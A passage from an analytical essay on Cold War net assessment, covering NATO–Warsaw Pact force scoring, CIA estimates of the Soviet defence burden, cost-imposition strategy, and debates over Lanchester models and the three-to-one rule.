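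Moorer had a reasonable point about expertise, because a civilian who has never moved a division may not know which figures to distrust. But Cohen later gave three reasons for civilian leadership: officers change jobs every two or three years, civilians find it easier to see a problem as a policymaker would, and officers tend to regard themselves as technical experts who should stay out of political questions. The record of military-led work was mixed. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had run the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, and its last report was awkward enough to anger a secretary of defense, but the Navy's 1974 paper favoured a scenario that suited what the Navy wanted to buy.

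Nixon approved Marshall's proposals in June, and on 1 September Kissinger commissioned the first national net assessment. According to the terms Skypek quotes, the study was to compare what it cost the United States and the Soviet Union to produce, maintain and operate "comparable military forces". It began with ground forces.

Cost was a sensible place to start a long-term comparison. According to Watts, Marshall had found in 1970 that an American F-4 fighter cost about $4 million and a Soviet MiG-21 about $1 million, and that American manpower was also more expensive. If such differences ran through both militaries, the United States might become unable to afford to keep competing.

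Deciding what counts as "comparable" is difficult. The F-4 was much larger than the MiG and could carry more weapons, so an analyst has to decide how many MiGs it is worth before comparing prices. If one F-4 is worth four MiGs, neither side has an advantage. The same problem arises with ground forces, where a cheaper division may also have fewer soldiers or less equipment. American analysts also had to estimate Soviet prices, because Moscow did not publish reliable ones.

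An answer to the study's question would have compared how efficient the rivals were. It could have explained why a gap between commitments and capabilities was growing, since a country that pays more for each division must spend more to keep a given promise. But it could not have shown that a gap existed, because the study's terms did not specify an ally, an attack or how many divisions the United States needed.

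Skypek reports no results from the assessment, which had barely begun when Marshall left for the Pentagon. In late November, the authority to start net assessments passed to the secretary of defense.

### Central Europe from 1965 to 1977

The March 1978 study of the military balance in Europe is a better guide to the Pentagon office's mature work. NATO's armies in Central Europe faced those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, across the border between East and West Germany. Watts reproduces the study's chart of how the two sides' ground forces had changed since 1965.

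The chart covers forces stationed in Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, the two Germanies, Poland and Czechoslovakia. It combines armour, anti-tank weapons and "firepower" such as artillery into a single score called weighted unit value. The analysts assigned each type of weapon a value based on its judged effectiveness, multiplied that by the number in service and summed the results. Armour was the largest part of the total on both sides.

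Between 1965 and 1977, NATO's score rose by 42% and the Warsaw Pact's by 69%. The ratio of the Pact's score to NATO's was 1.5 in 1965, 1.7 in 1970, 1.8 in 1975 and 1.85 in 1977. (The growth rates imply a 1965 ratio closer to 1.55, so the chart probably rounds it.) NATO's position relative to the Pact worsened even though its own forces became considerably stronger. A review of NATO alone would have shown only the improvement. If NATO's 1965 score is set at 100, the Pact's lead grew from about 55 points to about 121.

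The ratio had also risen faster in the late 1960s, by about 0.04 a year between 1965 and 1970, compared with a little over 0.02 a year from then until 1977. Marshall had asked whether the problem was getting worse, and it was, but more slowly than before. Because the figures are rounded, the slowdown may be smaller than they suggest.

The main asymmetry was that the Pact had many more tanks and guns, while the United States was ahead in sensors, computing and precision weapons. Watts writes that the worsening ratio prompted William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, to begin what he called the "offset strategy" in 1977. This was a programme to develop stealth aircraft, guided munitions, satellite navigation and the networks to connect them, so that NATO would not have to match the Pact tank for tank.

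Perry's project began in 1977, before the assessment came out in March 1978, so the finished paper cannot have caused the project. Perry may well have seen the trend in earlier drafts or other studies. A Pentagon research planning group had recognised in early 1975 that such technology could compensate for Soviet numbers. The assessment probably documented a problem that several people in the Pentagon already knew about and were starting to address.

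The chart shows the forces NATO and the Pact had, but not the forces NATO needed to keep its promise. That number depends on how large an advantage the defenders could withstand, which academics disputed for most of the 1980s. With NATO's 1965 score still set at 100, the Pact had about 263 points in 1977 and NATO had 142. If NATO could hold against up to twice its own strength, it needed 131 points and had enough to keep its promise. If it could hold against only one and a half times its strength, it needed 175 points and was 33 short.

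The chart also leaves out air forces, the reinforcements that both sides planned to bring in from further away, and the troops stationed in France. A score for weapons does not measure training, supplies or the quality of commanders. By itself, the chart therefore measures only a balance and its trend. It gives good reason to worry about the promise to defend West Germany, but it does not show how far short NATO would fall.

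### Forces set against strategy

President Carter's administration tried to connect net assessment with American commitments. In February 1977 Carter ordered a government-wide study, Presidential Review Memorandum 10 (PRM-10), in two parts. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, directed a net assessment that compared the military, economic, political and technological strength of the United States and its allies with that of their adversaries. The Defense Department led a separate review of military strategy and forces, which set out several strategies and worked out the forces and programmes each would need.

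The Defense Department's part came closer to measuring a commitment-capability gap than the Central European chart did, because it started from what the United States might commit to do. Defending West Germany at the border requires more troops in place than giving ground and counterattacking later. By estimating the cost of several strategies, the reviewers let the president choose between buying more forces and promising less. Huntington's part still compared rivals, but across a wider range of strengths than the military balances covered.

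Carter then issued Presidential Directive 18 in August 1977. He called for the United States to use its advantages in economic strength, technology and political support. He also ordered a force of light divisions that could move quickly to places such as the Persian Gulf or Korea. This force was partly a response to the risk of simultaneous conflicts, which an analyst who looked only at Central Europe would have missed.

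The Office of Net Assessment was examining a similar mismatch in nuclear strategy. American doctrine relied on "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society after absorbing a first strike. In August 1976 Marshall warned that this ability was eroding. More accurate Soviet missiles would threaten American missiles in their silos, leaving fewer for retaliation. Meanwhile the Soviets were building shelters for their leaders, dispersing industry and storing grain, so American retaliation would have to be larger to do the same damage.

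Watts told Skypek in an e-mail that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent findings from the office's major 1977–1979 assessments to the White House, where they went into several policy documents. One was Presidential Directive 59 of July 1980, which sought more limited options for nuclear strikes and explicitly targeted the Soviet leadership. Because Watts had served on Marshall's staff, his account is better evidence that the findings reached the White House than that they changed anyone's mind there.

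### The military-technical revolution

By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the office's best-known assessment had no single rival to compare with the United States. Andrew Krepinevich, a military assistant to Marshall, wrote this assessment, *The Military-Technical Revolution: A Preliminary Assessment*. It examined whether warfare was entering one of the rare periods in which new technology changes how armies fight.

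Krepinevich looked for four developments: new technology, new military systems that use it, new ways of operating those systems, and organisations that adapt to them. The technology alone was not enough. France and Britain also had tanks in 1940, and Germany's victory owed much to a better way of using them. Marshall likewise told a Senate subcommittee in 1995 that a revolution takes place only when new concepts of operation and, in many cases, new organisations develop.

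The assessment measured a trend. It warned that any country with a large lead in weapons could find some of them obsolete if a competitor reorganised first. But it could not measure a shortfall, because nobody had specified which commitment the United States would have to meet, against whom and when.

Marshall recommended that the secretary of defense set up a senior group to consider the implications. The group began work in 1994 under Deputy Secretary John Deutch, and Perry, by then secretary of defense, took part. The link between assessment and official response is clearer here than between the European balance assessment and the offset strategy. But a committee is a modest result, and it does not show that the armed services reorganised.

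### What remains secret

By 2014, the government had not released any of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's annual reports in full. The National Security Archive spent more than twelve years obtaining only the summaries for 1957 to 1963, and the Defense Department refused a 2001 request for reports from the Eisenhower period outright. The archive had first asked for some of the documents in 1993 and filed at least five appeals, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation.

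Outsiders can follow the Soviet attack fairly closely, but the deletions keep them from checking much of the American half of the "net" result. The 1956 memorandum of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives the megatons that landed on the United States and the share of each American service killed or wounded, but censors removed the lines on how much the American bombers delivered in return. A list from 1960, which the archive did obtain, gives the total megatons for each side in the earlier studies, but these totals do not show which targets were hit or what survived.

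Readers of the Pentagon office's papers may mistake an extract for the whole. The European chart, for example, contains no estimate of what NATO needed, but that one page doesn't show that the office never made one. The people who describe the unpublished work also tend to have taken part in it, as Watts did. Skypek relied on interviews with past and present members of the office and on memoranda from an unpublished collection. Participants know the material far better than outsiders do, but they are more likely to remember the papers that mattered than those that a secretary left unread.

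Secrecy also protects failed assessments from scrutiny. Anyone can test Krepinevich's argument because the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, published it in 2002. The report that angered McNamara was still classified in 2014, except for a short summary, so nobody outside the government could check whether General Quinn was right about the troops in West Germany.

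## Estimating what Soviet forces cost

American analysts also tried to work out whether the Soviet Union could afford to keep competing. Of the Cold War exercises, this came closest to comparing a country's commitments with its resources. The Soviet leadership wanted to match American nuclear forces, hold Eastern Europe and support allies further away, and had one economy to pay for it all. The usual measure was the defence burden, which is military spending as a share of a country's total output, or gross national product (GNP).

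The published Soviet budget was useless for estimating military costs. In the 1970s and early 1980s it put defence spending at 17 to 18 billion roubles a year, which in 1980 was 2.8% of GNP. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls the figure "a transparent lie". Two former Soviet officials later explained that the government had moved weapons purchases and military research to the part of the budget for developing the national economy, so the defence heading mainly covered the upkeep of the forces.

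### Counting weapons and pricing them

The CIA discarded the official figure and used what it called the building-block method. Analysts estimated how much of each item the Soviet forces bought or used in a year, multiplied each quantity by a price and added up the results. The quantities came from intelligence, but the prices took more work. *Military-Economic Estimating*, Kerlin's 1960s defence of the method, explains how analysts arrived at them.

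Analysts first gave an American manufacturer the specifications of a Soviet weapon and asked what it would charge the Pentagon to build it. The dollar price helped them compare the size of the two countries' programmes. To measure the burden on the Soviet economy, they needed to know what the weapon cost in roubles. They had real rouble prices for some aircraft and tanks. For other weapons, the manufacturer estimated the cost again, assuming Soviet materials, factories and wages.

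Analysts divided the rouble price by the dollar price and applied the resulting ratio to every weapon of the same broad type. Suppose one tank would cost $400,000 in the United States and 100,000 roubles in the Soviet Union. The ratio is 0.25 roubles to the dollar, so a second tank priced at $600,000 would come to 150,000 roubles. The CIA avoided using a single ratio for all weapons because some inputs were much scarcer in the Soviet Union than others.

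Unit costs also fall as a factory gains experience. Analysts drew a learning curve for each type of production and used it to estimate the price at the number of units they thought the Soviets had built, so a mistake in the count also affected the price. Sometimes they missed a factory. The estimates for 1960 to 1965 left out Airframe Plant No. 30, but Kerlin puts the error at only about 0.1 billion roubles over the whole period.

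### Why the errors compound

Analysts then had to divide the total by Soviet output, which was also an estimate. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren writes that official Soviet statistics were too few and too flawed to use directly, so the agency built its own national accounts from handbooks, journals and newspapers. Its figures for industrial growth in the late 1950s and early 1960s were about two percentage points a year below the official ones.

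Suppose analysts put military spending at 60 billion roubles and output at 500 billion, but have missed 30 billion of spending and counted 125 billion of output that did not exist. They would calculate that the military takes 12 percent of output, when the true share is 24 percent.

| What the analysts correct | Spending | Output | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 500 | 12% |
| Spending only | 90 | 500 | 18% |
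| Output only | 60 | 375 | 16% |
| Both | 90 | 375 | 24% |

The two corrections together double the burden, though neither would alone. But if analysts overstate both spending and output by a quarter, the errors cancel out and the burden they calculate is correct.

### The revision of 1976

In May 1976 the CIA announced that its estimates of Soviet defence spending had been far too low. A year earlier it had estimated spending at 29 billion roubles in 1970 and 34 billion in 1975. It now estimated 40 to 50 billion for 1970 and 55 to 60 billion for 1975. Defence's estimated share of GNP rose from less than 8% to between 11% and 13%.

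About 90% of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, and very little came from discovering more weapons, so the CIA did not change its view of the size or capabilities of Soviet forces. If anything, the revision made the Soviet Union's position look worse, because the same forces were using up much more of its economy than Washington had thought.

The timing made critics suspect that the CIA had raised its estimate to match a figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970, which had reached the West from a Soviet source. The agency replied that its own work on prices would have led to the revision anyway. Whoever was right, such a large change damaged confidence in the estimates at the Pentagon and in the Senate.

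### Critics on both sides

Marshall thought the CIA's estimate of the Soviet military burden was still too low, because it overstated Soviet output and left out some military costs. He and Abram Shulsky, another former Pentagon official, made the case again in a 2018 article, which Long (2018) reviews in *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*. Soviet producers had good reason to inflate their results. When planners measured glass by area, factories met their targets by making it thinner, and more of it broke. Some nominally civilian activities also probably served the military. Marshall had made similar criticisms in government in the 1970s, and he returned to Soviet output and the burden in an August 1988 memorandum.

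Some evidence from inside the CIA supported the point about output. In 1967 Gertrude Schroeder, one of its analysts, lived as a Soviet consumer in Moscow and other parts of the country, dressed in drab local clothes. She concluded that the agency's comparisons overstated Soviet living standards much more than she had supposed. Such observations were hard to turn into a number. Analysts could use a conservative figure that was defensible but probably too high, or a more realistic one that relied on their own judgement.

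The CIA accepted part of the argument about missing costs. Marshall's office paid for research at RAND on the "cost of empire", meaning Soviet military and economic aid to other communist countries. By 1986 the CIA was including these costs and put the burden for the late 1970s and early 1980s at 16% to 18%. Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis in the early 1980s, suspected that the true figure was between 25% and 40%. He described this as an instinct, so it is more evidence of doubt within the CIA than a rival estimate.

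William Lee, a former CIA employee, tried to estimate Soviet weapons production without using the agency's method. He took the total output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted what civilians were known to receive and treated most of the remainder as weapons. Soviet officials had worried as early as 1937 that foreigners might do this. The method is weak because a small percentage error in either figure can cause a much larger one in the remainder. If machinery output is 200 and civilians take 150, the remainder is 50. If civilians actually take 160, the remainder is only 40, so correcting an error of about 6% in the civilian figure reduces the remainder by a fifth.

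Other critics thought the CIA exaggerated Soviet spending. The economist Franklyn Holzman argued that its dollar comparisons were biased because each country uses more of what is cheap at home. For example, the Soviet Union had many poorly paid conscripts, and pricing them at American wages would make its army look very expensive. This is a good objection to the claim that the Soviet Union outspent the United States, but it applies less to estimates of the burden, which analysts calculated in roubles.

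Harrison sets the main estimates for 1980 side by side:

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's own), high | 107 | 17.3% |
| Lee, high | 106 | 17.1% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, low | 96 | 15.5% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Lee, low | 93 | 15.0% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget as restated in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
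| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

Lee accused the CIA of falling for Soviet disinformation, but his figures are almost the same as the CIA's. All the percentages also use the same official Soviet figure for GNP. If Marshall was right about output and actual GNP was a quarter lower, the CIA's 15.2% would become about 20% with the same military spending.

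SIPRI later moved closer to the CIA's position. In January 1988 it published a study whose American, British and French contributors thought true Soviet military spending was five to seven times the official figure, though it might still be far below the combined spending of the United States and its allies (Foyen, *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*).

### What the Soviet records showed

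The Soviet government began to correct its figures in 1989. In March its defence minister still claimed that military spending was 3% of GNP, but on 30 May Gorbachev admitted to 9%, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reported. The two former officials who explained the old deception later added items the new budget had left out, such as investment in arms factories, and this brought the 1989 total to 10% of GNP.

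Steinberg went to Moscow in 1990 and 1991 to ask statisticians and former defence-industry managers about hidden costs, but could not reach a total above 133 billion roubles for 1989, or about 14% of GNP. The Russian historian Irina Bystrova arrived at about 25% of output in the 1980s, but her figure is for the whole military-industrial complex, which may not be the same as military spending.

An even higher estimate comes from a document dated January 1981, which appears to be a Soviet commission's report on five years of defence spending. The British economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy in 1991 or 1992. Harrison thinks the document is probably genuine but cannot establish where it came from.

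This evidence rules out the old official figure but doesn't settle the rest of the dispute. A burden of 8% would have been heavy but perhaps bearable for a long time, while 25% would have left much less for investment and consumption.

Long defends the CIA by arguing that policymakers needed to know whether the Soviet economy was struggling to support its forces, not the exact cost, and that the agency told them it was struggling. In October 1981 the CIA's director sent President Reagan a paper warning that growth would soon be too slow to pay for investment, sustain past increases in defence spending and noticeably improve living standards all at once.

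The CIA could estimate the trend more easily than the level, but it made a serious mistake there too. In 1982 it projected that defence spending would grow by 4.5% a year while GNP grew by less than 2%. Even with GNP growing at 2%, a defence burden of 15% of GNP would reach about 19% in ten years. But in 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had been flat since 1976 and that growth in total defence spending had slowed. Its later figures, in constant prices, show the burden staying between 14% and 16% from 1960 to 1990. The Soviet leadership may already have been adjusting its forces to what it could afford.

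### Making the rival spend more

If the Soviet Union was short of resources, the United States could try to make the competition more expensive for it, an approach called cost imposition. In a 1972 RAND paper, Marshall had suggested steering the arms competition into areas where the United States had the advantage. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre 1990) describes the aim as achieving American goals at less cost than the Soviets would bear in pursuing theirs.

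Bombers were the standard example. A bomber can cross a border at any point, so the defender has to watch all of it. The Soviet Union had a very long border and a separate air defence service with a strong interest in guarding it. Suppose the United States spends $10 billion on low-flying bombers, and the Soviets respond with radars, missiles and fighters costing $25 billion. The Soviets have then spent $2.50 for each American dollar. If the Soviet economy is half the size of the American one, that spending takes up five times as large a share of it.

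The Pentagon had made a similar calculation in the 1960s, with the United States as the defender. Using CIA cost estimates, it found that for every dollar the Soviets spent on more attacking forces, the United States would have to spend $3 to protect 70% of its industry, $2 to protect 60%, or $1 to protect 40%.

James Schlesinger, Marshall's friend from RAND and the defense secretary who brought him to the Pentagon, applied the idea to the B-1 bomber. In December 1974 he told President Ford that the bomber would "force large air defense expenditures" on the Soviets and keep that money from going to more worrying programmes. He made the same argument for cruise missiles, which fly low enough to avoid many radars.

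Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made this approach official policy in February 1986 with the Competitive Strategies Initiative, whose task forces looked for ways to use American strengths against Soviet weaknesses. One task force studied a conventional war in Europe and another studied non-nuclear strategic weapons. The initiative had practically stopped by January 1989, so it can't have caused much of the Soviet spending of the Cold War, and Schlesinger's earlier weapons are a better test of the approach's effect on that spending.

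### Did American policy cause the spending?

Balzer (2024), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, argues that Schlesinger's approach worked. The United States deployed the B-1, cruise missiles and more accurate ballistic missiles in the 1980s, and Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8% in the middle of the decade. The CIA's figures also show total Soviet defence spending growing faster from 1985 to 1987, after ten years of flat weapons purchases. This timing is consistent with Balzer's argument, and the CIA found that Soviet planners used intelligence on Western weapons programmes when drawing up their own.

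But Balzer also gives much of the evidence against a large American effect on Soviet spending. German air raids on Moscow had left Soviet leaders preoccupied with air defence, and from 1945 to the early 1960s they spent more on it than on long-range nuclear forces. Air defence took 15% of their military budget in the 1960s, years before Schlesinger ran the Pentagon. American restraint did not reduce Soviet spending on missiles either. McNamara limited the United States to 1,054 land-based long-range missiles, and by 1975 the Soviet Union had 1,572. A senior Soviet official later attributed that build-up to "a kind of internal arms race" among Soviet arms makers.

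Supporters of cost imposition can reply that Schlesinger only meant to encourage a habit the Soviets already had. In that case, American policy can explain only the increase in spending, which seems to have been small. If air defence still took 15% of the military budget in the 1980s, a rise of 8% would have added 1.2% to military spending. With military spending at about 15% of Soviet output, that is less than 0.2% of output. The Soviets also built mobile missiles that were harder to destroy, so the full effect was probably larger, but nobody has shown how much of that programme was a response to American weapons. Noren leaves the American role in the 1985–87 increase as a question for historians.

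The Soviet collapse is even harder to blame on this spending. Harrison points out that Gorbachev cut military spending in the late 1980s to free resources for investment and consumption, but the economy still began to collapse in 1990. Noren puts more weight on badly designed reforms, along with falling energy prices, poor harvests and the Chernobyl disaster. Military spending probably made all of these harder to cope with.

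### Spending and fighting power

Cost estimates are most useful for judging whether a country can sustain its forces and whether the strain is growing. Kerlin argued that changes in the burden mattered more than its exact level, so analysts could tolerate some error if they measured it the same way every year. This is sensible, but a consistent method can still miss a change, as it did when the CIA took a long time to notice that Soviet weapons purchases had levelled off.

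A year's spending is a poor guide to what forces can do, partly because most of their weapons date from earlier years. Hildebrandt (1980), in *Military Expenditure, Force Potential, and Relative Military Power*, tried to correct for this with an index called "force potential". The index is annual spending minus research and net additions to the stock of weapons, since both pay for future strength, plus an interest charge on the existing stock and any loss from falling weapons prices. Suppose a country with a stock worth 250 spends 100, including 15 on research and 20 on enlarging the stock. With Hildebrandt's interest rate of 12% and no change in prices, its force potential is 100 − 15 − 20 + 30, or 95.

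For the Soviet Union, the index grew at about the same rate as spending from 1967 to 1977, although Hildebrandt had to assume that Soviet weapons lasted as long as American ones. The index still measures forces by their cost, so an army that overpaid for its tanks would score higher than one that bought the same tanks for less. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, warned Congress in 1978 against inferring military effectiveness from cost estimates alone.

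## Combat models and force scores

Because spending is a poor guide to fighting power, analysts also tried to score the forces themselves. The simplest approach, counting divisions, had misled Washington badly. Kupchan (1989) recalls in *Setting Conventional Force Requirements*, a review of the research on conventional forces, that until the mid-1960s the United States credited the Warsaw Pact with 175 divisions and assumed each was as strong as a NATO division. The Pact had neither the money nor the men for that many. Yet the defence of Europe looked so hopeless that American officials largely neglected even cheap steps, such as arranging supplies for the forces they already had.

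### Scoring a division

In 1972 the US Army asked its Concepts Analysis Agency for a better measure. The agency developed weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values (WEI/WUV), and the Pentagon's net assessors later used weighted unit values to chart the Central European balance.

A weapon effectiveness index compares a weapon with a standard one of the same type, which scores 1. The agency had nine categories, each with its own formula. For armoured personnel carriers, which take infantry into battle, the formula was

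index = 0.3 × firepower + 0.3 × mobility + 0.15 × survivability + 0.25 × troops carried

A carrier with twice the firepower of the standard vehicle, the same mobility and survivability, and room for 80% as many troops would score 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.2, or 1.25. Firepower, mobility and survivability each had their own formula, and the first version of the mobility formula had eleven parts. Where the agency could not measure something, it asked a panel of officers and other experts to agree on a figure.

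To score a whole unit, analysts multiply the number of each weapon by its index, add the results within each category, and multiply each subtotal by a category weight. Experts also chose these weights, which differ between attack and defence. Watts reprints a calculation by the Congressional Budget Office for an imaginary American division of the late 1970s. The division has 150 older M60A3 tanks with an index of 1.11 and 150 new M1 tanks with an index of 1.31, which count as 363 standard tanks. The weight for tanks is 94, so they contribute 363 × 94 = 34,122 points.

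| Category | Number | Number × index | Category weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Anti-tank weapons | 699 | 350 | 73 | 25,573 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Small arms | 2,295 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,089 |
| Artillery | 93 | 96 | 99 | 9,468 |
| Attack helicopters | 39 | 53 | 109 | 5,762 |
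| Mortars | 95 | 94 | 55 | 5,151 |
| Air defence weapons | 24 | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
| Division total | | | | 122,696 |

(Some rows differ slightly from the product of their columns because of rounding.)

The weak point is adding the categories together. An M1 tank is worth about 123 points and an M16 rifle 4, so one tank counts as much as 31 rifles. The division could replace all 300 tanks with about 8,500 more rifles and keep the same score, but no commander would accept the exchange.

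In 1986 Marshall's office and the CIA began a project to compare several scoring systems. Marshall wrote that such measures had helped his office understand long-term trends, but that they "clearly fail as predictors of outcomes". In 1992 Edward Vandiver, who ran the agency that had invented WEI/WUV, told Marshall that nobody knew what the scores meant, because nobody had defined what one point was. Soviet analysts, by contrast, stated their scores as exchange rates, with one tank worth four or five artillery pieces.

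### Lanchester's square law

A score describes forces before they fight. Getting from there to an outcome takes a model of how each side wears the other down. The best-known comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who in 1914 proposed that when soldiers have long-range firearms, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers, and let β and ρ be the number of enemies that each Blue or Red soldier puts out of action per unit of time. Then

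dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that βB² − ρR² stays the same throughout the battle. The two forces are therefore evenly matched when βB² = ρR². This is the square law, under which doubling a force's numbers quadruples its fighting strength.

Suppose 1,000 Blue soldiers meet 500 equally good Red ones. Blue destroys Red and has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, soldiers left. Blue could then defeat a second group of 500 and have 707 left, defeat a third and have 500 left, and be evenly matched with a fourth. A force of 1,000 can therefore fight 2,000 to a draw if the 2,000 arrive in groups of 500, one after another. If 500 soldiers had to face all 1,000 at once, each would need to be four times as effective as an opponent to have an even chance.

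The law requires that everyone is in range from the start, that neither side gets reinforcements, and that β and ρ never change. A 1954 study found that a model of this kind fitted the battle of Iwo Jima reasonably well, but most later studies found that it described large battles poorly.

Watts thinks the most damaging evidence came from the analyst Robert McQuie, who in 1987 examined 80 defeats from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Half of the beaten attackers gave up before losing 4% of their men, and half of the beaten defenders before losing 8%. McQuie attributed 64% of the defeats to enemy manoeuvre, such as encirclement or a breakthrough, and only 12% to losses from enemy fire. These causes are hard to separate, since a line may break because gunfire has thinned it. But if most armies stop fighting long before the enemy destroys them, a model that tracks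 only their destruction will often fail to explain why they lost.

### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers have long used the simpler rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Marshall mentioned this ratio in 1966 as the usual figure and thought such measures extremely crude. The local balance matters a great deal because it can differ from the overall one. In 1940 the Allies had more troops than Germany overall but, as Skypek notes, fewer in the sector where the main German breakthrough came.

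The rule also has a version about casualties. According to a 1992 RAND formulation, attacker and defender lose the same fraction of their forces at 3:1 if the defender has prepared positions in mixed terrain. The Dupuy Institute, a private organisation that studies historical combat data, quotes this version in a 2009 article. Equal fractional losses at 3:1 mean that each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker under the square law, but only three times as effective under Lanchester's alternative "linear law", in which strength rises only in proportion to numbers.

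In 1993, McQuie tested force ratios against 571 battles fought between 1600 and 1973, apparently by comparing the numbers of troops on each side. When the attacker had an advantage of between 3.5 and 4 to 1, the defender still won 36% of the time. When the defender had between 1.33 and 4 times as many troops as the attacker, the defender won only 45% of the time. Numbers made a clear difference only when the attacker had at least 4.6 times as many troops, in which case the defender won 17% of the time.

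Later figures from the Dupuy Institute are similar. In its Second World War cases, the most common attacks had odds between 1:1 and 1.5:1, and the attacker won 63% of them. In 20 cases after 1945, slightly or considerably outnumbered attackers won 75% of the time. The institute therefore regards three-to-one as a planning factor, not a historical finding. But most of the 752 cases in its division-level database come from the Second World War. In seven earlier cases, slightly outnumbered attackers won only 29% of the time.

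These data refute the idea that an attacker with a force ratio below 3:1 will normally lose. They don't show that numbers hardly matter, because generals choose when to attack. A general with fewer troops usually attacks only with some other advantage, such as surprise or better soldiers, so the small forces in the sample are not typical. The counts also cover whole battles, while the 3:1 rule applies to the point of attack.

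### Could NATO hold Central Europe?

These arguments became politically important in the 1980s, when the journal *International Security* published a long dispute over whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons. The American scholars John Mearsheimer, Barry Posen and Joshua Epstein were fairly optimistic about NATO's chances, but each used a different method.

Mearsheimer opened the debate in 1982 with *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*. According to Wikipedia's entry on the article, he argued that the Pact probably could not achieve surprise, would mobilise too slowly, and would get stuck in West Germany's built-up areas. He expected the Pact to have at most about a 2:1 advantage across the whole front, so NATO's main task was to prevent the Soviets from concentrating enough forces to break through in one place.

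An attacker with a 2:1 advantage across a front can have a much larger advantage in some sectors. Suppose NATO has eight divisions, one in each of eight sectors, and the Pact has sixteen. The Pact can put one division in each of six sectors and five in each of the other two, giving it a 5:1 advantage in those two. NATO's safety depends on noticing the build-up and moving reserves in time, and on how many divisions can fit on a stretch of front. Posen took one armoured division per 12.5 kilometres as the theoretical maximum, which would allow four on a front of 50 kilometres.

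Posen (1984), in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, argued that NATO needed a careful assessment of the balance before it could choose sensibly which improvements to buy. He used a model that tracks losses and the movement of the front, based on casualty rates, speed of advance, air power effects and reinforcement rates set by the user. He used the 3:1 rule to check whether his assumptions were plausible, and multiplied NATO's weapon scores by 1.5 to correct what he considered a bias in the scoring. Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, concluded that the two sides' ground forces were roughly equal once analysts credited NATO for its greater effort in command and logistics and made reasonable assumptions about mobilisation.

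This multiplier has a large effect. Another analyst, Andrew Hamilton, estimated that after 100 days of mobilisation the Pact would have the equivalent of 81 American armoured divisions in Central Europe and NATO would have 46, a ratio of 1.76 to 1. Multiplying NATO's figure by 1.5 gives 69 and reduces the ratio to 1.17.

On Hamilton's figures, as on the Pentagon's 1978 chart, the size of any gap depended on the ratio NATO could withstand:

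| Pact advantage NATO could withstand | Divisions NATO needed | Divisions NATO had | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 54 | 46 | 8 |
| 2 to 1 | 40.5 | 46 | −5.5 (covered) |
| 3 to 1 | 27 | 46 | −19 (covered) |

Kupchan points out that the practical debate in the United States was about adding or removing one or two divisions. The uncertainty about the correct ratio was many times larger.

### Epstein's alternative

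Epstein rejected both the 3:1 rule and Lanchester's equations. He objected that in Lanchester's model a defender stands still until one side is destroyed, whereas real defenders retreat. In his own model, the defender withdraws when daily losses exceed a threshold, such as 5%, trading territory for time. The attacker adjusts the pace of the offensive according to its losses. Epstein concluded that NATO had no reason to fall short of its requirements, especially if all the allies kept their promises, the United States moved one heavy division from its Persian Gulf force to Europe, and NATO prepared obstacles on the ground. The Congressional Budget Office used his equations in its 1988 study of the European balance.

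Epstein's model held the exchange ratio, the number of attackers lost for each defender lost, constant. Kupchan gives an example in which 1,400 attackers fight 1,000 defenders, the attackers lose 5% of their force each day, and the exchange ratio is 1.4. After one day there are 1,330 attackers and 950 defenders, which is still 1.4 to 1. If the attackers start with 2,800, their advantage grows from 2.8 to 1 to more than 3.1 to 1 in two days. If they start with fewer than 1,400, the balance moves in the defender's favour. When the starting force ratio is close to the exchange ratio, a small error in the exchange ratio can therefore change which side the model predicts will win.

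With the exchange ratio fixed, retreating couldn't change who won the ground battle. It could only give aircraft more time to affect the result. Kupchan also doubted that retreating always reduces losses. At Jitra in Malaya in December 1941, an Indian unit stopped a Japanese attack, received orders to withdraw at three in the afternoon, and was in full flight by half past four.

### Cohen's attack and the replies

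Eliot Cohen, who had worked for Marshall, criticised the optimists in his summer 1988 article *Toward Better Net Assessment*. Skypek cites it as a warning against relying too heavily on the size and position of forces. Cohen also argued that analysts cannot separate military questions from political ones. One of his objections was that the optimists had dismissed a "standing start" attack, in which the Soviets would attack with forces already in place, without the mobilisation that would have warned NATO.

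The journal's spring 1989 issue carried letters from Mearsheimer, Posen and Cohen, along with long articles by Mearsheimer and Epstein about the 3:1 rule. The historian Trevor Dupuy, whose organisation had compiled the battle data, defended that work in the next issue, and the editors then ended the exchange, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016).

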